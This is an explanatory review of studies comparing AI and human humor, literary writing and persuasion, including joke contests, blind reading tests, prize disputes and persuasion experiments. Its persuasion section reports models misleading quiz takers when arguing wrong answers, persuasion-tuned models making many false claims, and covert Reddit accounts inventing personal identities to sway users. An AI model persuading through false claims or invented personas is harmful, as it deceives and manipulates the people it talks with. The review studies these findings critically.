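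Which baseline matters depends on the claim. Ordinary people have full human intelligence, so writing funnier jokes than they do is enough to cast doubt on the belief that humor is AI-complete. Judging whether comedy writers will lose work requires a comparison with professionals, and the evidence there is much thinner. In that comparison, ChatGPT also had 50 of the professionals' headlines to imitate, so it relied on a style they had invented.

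### Contests between models

The largest humor test of 2026 had no human contestants. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), 37 teams entered programs that wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese or captions for short looping animations. To stop programs from reciting old jokes, the organizers required each joke to include an unusual pair of words or respond to a recent headline. People voted by choosing the better of two entries, and anyone on the internet could vote, according to the competition's MWAHAHA results page.

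The organizers also entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems did at best marginally better. In early 2023 ChatGPT had failed to invent presentable jokes under odd constraints, but by the time of the competition a cheap model could do it on request.

Tikhonov and Ivanov, whose system came first in English and Chinese, think the hard part is now choosing the best joke. For each prompt, they generated 50 candidates with GPT-5 and two Claude models, then used a separate program, trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes, to pick one. When they asked a language model which of two jokes was better, its answer matched the human choice only 32 to 41% of the time. Random guessing would match 50%, so either the model tended to pick the jokes people liked less or the scoring counted undecided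 answers as wrong. Their trained program matched 64 to 83% of human choices on the kind of jokes it was trained on. But a version trained on Reddit votes fell to 51 or 52% on two other collections, which suggests that one audience's taste poorly predicts another's.

This makes it risky to let models do the judging, as Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, did in order to rank nine models. Two models served as judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and compared jokes in pairs with the help of a checklist from a linguistic theory of humor. Ajayi and Mitra turned the wins and losses into ratings $R$, fitted so that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

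$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

GPT-5 came first. On the prompts from the SemEval competition, it was rated 1307.5 and the runner-up, Kimi K2, was rated 1156.9, so GPT-5 should win about 70% of their contests. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so no fixed point on the scale represents human ability. Placing people on the scale would require entering jokes they wrote, which Ajayi and Mitra did not do.

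The researchers checked the judges against three people on 90 pairs of jokes. Agreement among the three people was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and adding Llama's verdicts changed it only to 0.43. Llama therefore predicted a person's taste about as well as another person did, though neither predicted it very well.

The ranking may also favor HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra built themselves. It came third on one set of prompts and fourth on the other, close to or above much larger systems. *HumorGen* (2026) describes training it on jokes that Llama 3.3 70B had picked as the best. Llama was then the main judge in the ranking, so HumorGen-7B may partly have learned to write jokes that Llama rates highly. The second judge put the models in a similar order, but a smaller Qwen 2.5 model had written some of the training jokes.

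Two other papers from 2026 also found that models judge humor differently from people. *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) compared five sizes of one model family. A model judge ranked them in exact order of size, but human annotators found no significant overall difference in funniness. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models pick the funniest card in 9,894 rounds of a party game. The models agreed with one another far more than with the human players, partly because they favored cards in certain positions on the list.

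In *Navigating the Joke Space*, Amir, Ngo and colleagues (2026) had three professional comedians rate 400 jokes by two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They did this to test automatic measures of originality, not to compare the models with human writers. None of these 2026 studies compared a frontier model's jokes with a professional's in front of a live audience.

### Explaining a joke

People can be good at writing jokes but bad at explaining them, or the reverse, and the two abilities are also separate in models. The ChatGPT of early 2023 correctly explained 23 of its 25 jokes, including puns that depend on sound, such as the bicycle that was "two-tired". But it also invented explanations for jokes that didn't work. It wrote one about a cookie that went to the gym to get "a-cookie-dized", and explained this as a pun on "categorized". Its explanations of well-known puns could also have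 come from its training text.

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, HumorBench, built from about 300 captioned cartoons, most of them from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest or a cartoon archive. The model reads a description of the drawing and explains the caption. Experts listed the points that a correct explanation of each caption must contain, 499 in all, and GPT-4o checked whether each was there. OpenAI's o3 did best, covering 87.5% of the points. It covered about 60% of the 100 points that models missed most often.

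Here too a model graded the explanations, though it agreed with human experts on 92% of a sample. It passed about 15% of the explanations that should have failed and failed about 7% of those that should have passed. HumorBench scores seem to understate the best models' performance, although Narad and colleagues conclude that the scores are upper bounds. Because the best models give far more good explanations than bad ones, the grader wrongly fails more of their explanations than it wrongly passes. Correcting o3's score for both kinds of error raises it to about 92%, assuming the grader's error rates for o3 were the same as for the three models in the sample.

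Some of the hard cases look easy to people. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help "carrying the groceries". Only 40% of the models stated that the swimmer was the groceries. Some of the rest may have missed the joke, and others may have left this out because it was obvious.

Explaining jokes seems to draw on general reasoning. Models that did well on HumorBench also tended to do well on science questions and abstract puzzles, and two models got better at explaining cartoons after extra training only in mathematics and other technical subjects. HumorBench can't show whether that training also makes a model funnier, because it tests only how well models explain humor.

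## Can readers tell AI fiction and poetry from human work, and which do they prefer?

General readers usually can't tell a short AI poem or passage from a human one, and they often prefer the AI's when they aren't told the source. In the most informative experiment so far, professionally trained writers strongly preferred human prose, but they leaned toward the AI's after researchers trained the model on the books of the author it was imitating.

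Jefferson demanded a sonnet written out of emotion, but recent objections are often about the writing itself. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and said that great fiction is the opposite. A blind comparison can test Vara's claim, which describes how one product writes by default, but not Jefferson's.

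### Fifty poems by ChatGPT

The best-known test of poetry is by Porter and Machery (2024), whose title calls AI poems "indistinguishable" from human ones. Davis (2024) describes their method in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Porter and Machery picked ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and five fairly short poems by each, avoiding the most famous. Then they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, good or bad.

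In one experiment, each participant saw the ten poems for one named poet and guessed which ones the poet had written. They were right 46.6% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious Amazon reviews. In the other, participants rated ten of the hundred poems on 14 qualities and tended to score ChatGPT's higher, including for rhythm and beauty. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with their assigned poet. Those with more experience did not do measurably better.

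Random guessing would get half the answers right, so a lower score suggests that readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When participants explained their guesses, they complained more often that the human poems didn't "make sense". Porter and Machery proposed that non-experts like the AI poems because they convey a mood or theme plainly, while the human poems reward a kind of study that most readers have no time for.

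Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, finds ChatGPT's poems dreadful but accepts this explanation. He points out that most of the ten poets did not write for a mass audience, and that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. If he is right, the ratings measured how easy a poem was to read at least as much as its quality.

Davis rejects the word "indistinguishable". One of the fifty ChatGPT poems copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 were in four-line stanzas, nearly all with the simplest rhyme schemes. Davis therefore proposed a rule to call a poem ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly sorts about 88% of the poems from each source. The human poems it misclassifies are mainly Shakespeare's sonnets.

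Davis devised the rule after looking at the poems, so it might do worse on new ones from ChatGPT, though it correctly identified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. The study therefore shows that its readers did not know what ChatGPT's verse looked like, which is a weaker result than the title suggests. A few guesses counted as wrong were also partly right, because ChatGPT had copied a famous line from Byron and a whole stanza from Emily Dickinson.

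Knowing how models write seems to help people spot AI text more than brief training does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which training raised people's accuracy at spotting text from GPT-3, an older model, to only about 55%. But people who used language models daily for their own writing identified AI nonfiction with high accuracy.

Other readers may assume that whatever they like is human. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared a human and an AI translation of the same passage. They correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons, about what guessing would give. In 28 of the 30, they thought the translation they liked better was the human one. Anyone who makes this assumption and prefers AI poems will score below 50%, as Porter and Machery's readers did.

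Ordinary readers disagreed with critics long before computers wrote anything. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students judged thirteen unsigned poems. Some praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. So general readers' preference for AI writing doesn't predict what experts will think of it.

### Experts judge the stories

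For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked experts to judge stories by humans and AI. They worked with eight creative writing specialists to adapt a standard psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten other specialists, including professors and literary agents, applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, with three specialists judging each story. Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote one story for each of the same 12 plots.

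The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's passed 30% and ChatGPT's 9%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but well on each story's total score (a correlation of 0.69), so the gap reflects more than one judge's taste. When the models applied the same tests, their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'.

The phrase "the false promise of creativity" in the paper's subtitle goes further than the evidence, which covers only three models from 2023, used without modification. The paper's first author later led an experiment in which the model was prepared differently.

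### One model, two verdicts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programs in creative writing. Several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. Each brief asked for a passage of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. It included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what should happen, taken from a real passage by that author. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no deadline. They produced 150 passages in the styles of 50 authors.

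In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same brief. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on chosen examples. They did this separately for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's complete works as ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage.
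3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to produce the author's actual passage when given the description.
4. They gave this copy the description for the contest passage, whose original they had kept out of the training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The readers chose which passage was better written and, with the original in front of them, which was closer to the author's style.

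Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If $p$ is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage, the odds of picking it are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds of picking the human one are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

$$OR = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{\sqrt{OR}}{1+\sqrt{OR}}$$

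An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won 74% of the comparisons, not 89% as one might think. Converted this way, the results are:

| Readers and question | Prompted models: AI's share of wins (odds ratio) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: AI's share of wins (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
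| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The trained writers preferred human prose to the prompted models' by almost three to one. After fine-tuning, they slightly preferred the AI's prose for quality (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%) and clearly preferred it for style. General readers already favored the AI's prose before any fine-tuning, but their agreement with one another about quality was barely above chance, at about 0.1 out of a possible 1. The trained writers' agreement was 0.41 in the first round and 0.67 in the second.

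The first round used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors, so the training wasn't the only difference between them. The choice of authors doesn't explain the reversal, though, because fine-tuning raised the AI's share of wins for quality with 24 of the 30 authors and for style with 29.

Fine-tuning at least partly removed the style that Vara complained of. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the higher a passage's AI-likelihood score from the detector, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for some of that link. The link largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

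With only a prompt, as in the first round, GPT-4o could not write literary prose to an expert's standard. It could after further training, which cost a median of $81 per author, so someone who had seen only the first round could have underestimated it. A retrained model is arguably a different model, but that hardly matters to a publisher or a novelist, because anyone with the ebooks and a modest budget could have made one.

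The contest still left out much of what novelists do. The brief supplied events that the real author had invented, and both the models and the writers imitated that author's voice. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they had read before. The experiment also used only one fine-tuned passage per author, so the second verdict rests on 30 pieces of AI writing. It is strong evidence that a model can write a short scene in an established style, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can invent a story or a new style.

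Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report interviews with 21 of the 28 writers after they learned whether the passages they had chosen were by AI or humans. Many said that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to value writing for its process and intention instead of the quality of the result. This could be the AI effect, or these writers may always have cared about intention and never had to say so. Either way, they had moved from Vara's kind of objection to Jefferson's.

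Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a much larger but less careful test with a similar result, a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers. Readers in these blind tests might also have judged differently if they had been told which passages were AI, although *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable drop in ratings for short fiction labeled as AI.

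### Good stories that resemble one another

A reader who judges one text at a time can't tell that the next hundred would be much like it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) describe this problem in their title, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Both effects can occur together because each text can be good on its own even when the set has little diversity. A program that gave every customer the same excellent story would win most blind comparisons, despite offering no variety.

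The older experiments show signs of this. ChatGPT kept repeating the same 25 jokes, and all five of its T. S. Eliot imitations mention a city or cityscape.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for sameness in newer models and longer work. They took 10,272 published short stories and had a model infer a writing prompt from each. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini, in a separate run, answered 304 questions about each story, mostly about plot, character and structure, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample.

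Even without any information about style, a program using these answers could separate human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. It did almost as well after the researchers had a model edit the clichés and purple prose out of some of the stories. These are some of the differences:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
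| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

Vara's complaint about predictable plots therefore still partly applies to 2026 models. It is also consistent with the fine-tuning result, because the models in that experiment were told what should happen and tested on how they wrote it, whereas *StoryScope* mostly measures what happens.

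The AI stories were also more alike. Human stories were about 22% farther from the average human story than a typical model's stories were from that model's average. Russell and colleagues also report that human stories were much more likely to be among the rarest in the collection, but that measure favors the human stories. It rates a story's rarity by its distance from its nearest neighbors, and the collection had five AI stories for every human one, so an AI story had more potential neighbors.

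The human stories also came from many writers, so the study can't rule out that a single novelist may reuse plots as often as GPT-5.4 does. But the comparison with many writers is the relevant one for readers, because many people now use the same few models.

Sameness matters most when someone is looking for the best story. Suppose the quality of human stories follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI stories average 0.5 but vary only half as much. A random AI story then beats a random human one about 67% of the time. But the best of 100 human stories would score about 2.5 on average, and the best of 100 AI stories only about 1.75. These numbers are invented, and Russell and colleagues measured variety in storytelling, not in quality. Still, Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with memes, where GPT-4o had the highest average but people made most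 of the four funniest.

There is less evidence about whole books. In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that a language model "in its current form" could not sustain quality and plot over thousands of words, but that it was only a matter of time before one could. For *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues summarized public-domain novels at several levels of detail, then trained a model to work back from the summaries to the novels. They report that it outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. Like *HumorRank*, the study compares models only with one another.

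People are already selling AI novels. Russell and colleagues note that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. The author Coral Hart said that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. Neither figure measures the quality of the books.

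### Prizes and publishing disputes

In 2026 publishers and prize juries repeatedly had to decide whether a person had written a text, and they could not settle the question by reading it. In March the publisher Hachette canceled the US edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped distributing the book in Britain. The AI detector Pangram attributed about 78% of the text to AI. The author, Mia Ballard, denies having written it with AI and says an editor made AI-assisted changes to an earlier, self-published version, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article.

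Jamir Nazir was accused of using AI after his story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram, run on all the winning stories since 2012, classified this one and two others as involving at least some AI. The Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and he went on to win the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The magazine *Granta* has stopped publishing the winners.

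The Caine Prize for African writing faced the same problem in October. A detector classed almost all of the winning story, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", as AI-generated. Kundizeza denies it, and the organizers were still investigating mid-month, according to LiFO's *Κέρδισε μεγάλο λογοτεχνικό βραβείο* (2026).

Rowohlt canceled its German edition of Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* over what it called undisclosed AI use. Éditions du Boréal in Quebec kept the book on sale, and Orélien denies using AI in it, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026).

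None of these cases establishes that a model wrote an acclaimed work, because the public evidence is mostly detector scores. In the fine-tuning experiment, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 150 human passages, but that result is consistent with wrongly flagging up to 2% of human-written entries. Those passages also came from writers living in the United States, and Kejera argues that detectors are biased against people who write "non-standard" English.

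A detector's failure to flag a text is also weak evidence that a person wrote it, since Pangram missed 97% of the fine-tuned passages. Some companies now sell software that records an author's typing as evidence of human work, but Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has pointed out that a person could type out a model's text.

Disclosed cases are more informative. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award permits AI, and in 2026 its organizers counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such prizes, three of the four winners in the general division had used AI in some way. The top winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another started from ChatGPT's material and rewrote it extensively.

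A Slovak poetry collection from 2021 may have the largest share of machine writing of any disclosed winner on Yu's list. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, a much weaker model than the one behind ChatGPT, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected from its poems and edited them lightly. The book won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original poetry collection. Unlike Porter and Machery, who kept the first five poems ChatGPT produced for each poet, Husárová and Panák could discard whatever they didn't like.

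## Are models as persuasive as people?

In the largest comparison so far, models from 2025 and 2026 changed people's minds in typed conversations more than any group of human persuaders did, including champion debaters. Frey and Osborne treated a need for persuasion as protecting a job from automation, but that protection now looks weak for arguments made by text. However, most of the change in people's views fades within months, and chatbots in everyday use have few opportunities to argue for anything.

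### How researchers measure persuasion

A full experiment has four steps, though many leave out the last:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assign them at random to talk with a model, with a human persuader or, as a control, with a partner who discusses something unrelated.
3. Participants rate the statement again.
4. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask once more to see how much of the change is left.

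Suppose each group starts with an average rating of 49. The people who talked with the model end at 62, those who talked with a person at 57, and the control group at 50. We subtract the control group's average because answers drift a little when people answer the same question twice. The model's effect is then 12 points and the person's is 7, so the model leads by 5. Researchers usually call these units percentage points, but an effect of 12 means that the average rating rose 12 points more than the control group's, not that 12% of people changed sides.

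Persuasion experiments measure whether a message changed the participant's attitude. This is a firmer outcome than the ratings in most tests of empathy, humor and fiction, where judges said how good a piece of work was. Someone can admire a leaflet without changing their mind, and Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate its success. Attitudes are still self-reported, though, and participants may shift their answers to please the researchers, so some experiments measure choices that cost the participant money.

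### A debate and a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 US adults debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant, with ten minutes for an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

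GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it, raising the odds that a participant would move toward the opponent's side by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

The best-known number from the experiment is that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive "64.4% of the time". This is the odds of 1.812 to 1 expressed as a probability (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). It excludes cases in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, which would be common on a five-point scale. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's lead was 0.36 of a point on that scale. Participants in the other three conditions tended to move toward the side they had been arguing, so part of GPT-4's lead came from avoiding that shift.

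In the experiment, the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal information was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and, in *Author Correction*, withdrew the comparison that many readers had taken as proof that personal data makes models more persuasive.

The human debaters earned a flat fee of about $3, however persuasive they were. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a study that other papers cite under the name of its coauthor Philipp Schoenegger, paid persuaders for results. Their 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer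 on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it told the truth, and harmed them more when it misled them. Quiz takers lost money for wrong answers, so politeness toward the researchers can't easily explain these results.

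Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion about 13 points more often than a person's. The gap fell by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later suggestions less often (60.5%, down from 72.6%), but there was no similar drop for human persuaders. An experiment with a single conversation could therefore overstate how well a model persuades someone who has seen it be wrong.

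The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the same human persuaders, though it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. The researchers recruited the quiz takers for this follow-up separately, so the comparison is less reliable.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared models with one another instead of with people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. These are the approximate gains from several changes:

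| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | 2.9 |
| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

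The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone who tested the small model only with a plain prompt would have underestimated its effect by about a third.

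Salvi and colleagues' corrected result on personalization is compatible with the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting, but it appeared before the correction.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, true or not. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The researchers estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift attitudes by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

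False claims do not seem to be more persuasive because they are false. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones.

### Why the pooled difference is close to zero

Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons between models and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference favored the models by a Hedges' $g$ of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). By the conversion used for empathy ratings, someone who heard from a model would end up more convinced than someone who heard from a person about 51% of the time.

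This does not contradict Salvi and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, because the average includes both experiments. The other studies in the pool bring it down. Seven of the 12 comparisons used one written message, so neither the model nor the human writer could answer objections, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two measured how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, so the pool contains no newer models. As with the empathy studies, most of the variation between the results (here about three quarters) reflected real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one comparison.

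When the researchers analyzed format, topic and model together, models did much better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. That fits the other evidence, but the analysis used five predictors to explain only 12 results. It also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is a reason not to rely on it.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with a human advocate for immigration in August 2025. All four had a larger effect than the advocate. But the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while participants in a typical conversation read 614 words from the model, several times what a person usually says in a minute.

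Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders a much better chance. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three, UK participants discussed a policy issue by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. All but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

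| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and had about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
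| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than both ordinary workers and coached debaters, but its lead over the workers was twice as large, so the size of the result depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person.

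Speed explains most of this. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

At the same length and pace, the models were about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Whether the extra speed counts as persuasive skill depends on the purpose of the test. It should count for anyone setting a threshold for persuasion risk, because a political campaign using a model would have no reason to slow it down. It is weaker evidence that models understand an audience better than people do.

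Typing may also have held people back. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, roughly a quarter of normal speaking speed. The platform also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for an answer. In speech, a person could deliver facts much faster, and a model would have to keep to a speed listeners can follow. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so it is unclear how much of the AI's lead would remain in spoken conversation.

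The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. They chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Because the money was real, this is stronger evidence than a rating, though giving up part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice. Canvassers also normally work in person, where donors can see them.

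### How long the change lasts

Salvi et al. and Liu et al. measured persuasion only during or right after the conversation. Hackenburg et al. (2025) asked people again after a month and found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

Much less of the effect remained after a longer gap. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the debater experiments rated the policy issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

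The AI's lead therefore shrank to 1.5 points. The small effect that remained is some evidence that people hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they had little reason to keep that up for ten months. We can't tell from single conversations whether the effects of repeated ones would add up or, as in the quiz, weaken.

### Persuasion outside a paid conversation

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In the 2025 study of 19 models, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Still, they had already agreed to take part, and few people spend a quarter of an hour debating policy with a chatbot without being asked to.

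In one early field test of AI persuasion, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025, without the users' knowledge or consent. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, had a model pick the best and posted it after a delay.

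The design could show that unpaid readers award deltas to AI comments. A delta doesn't measure how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted, because it is a single public gesture with no rating beforehand and no follow-up. The design also couldn't compare AI fairly with people, since the forum's human members choose which posts to answer. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI accounts claimed identities and experiences in 43% of the 1,532 comments they analyzed, so people may have awarded some of the deltas in response to invented life stories. The released data do not link comments to models or conditions, so outsiders cannot check what worked.

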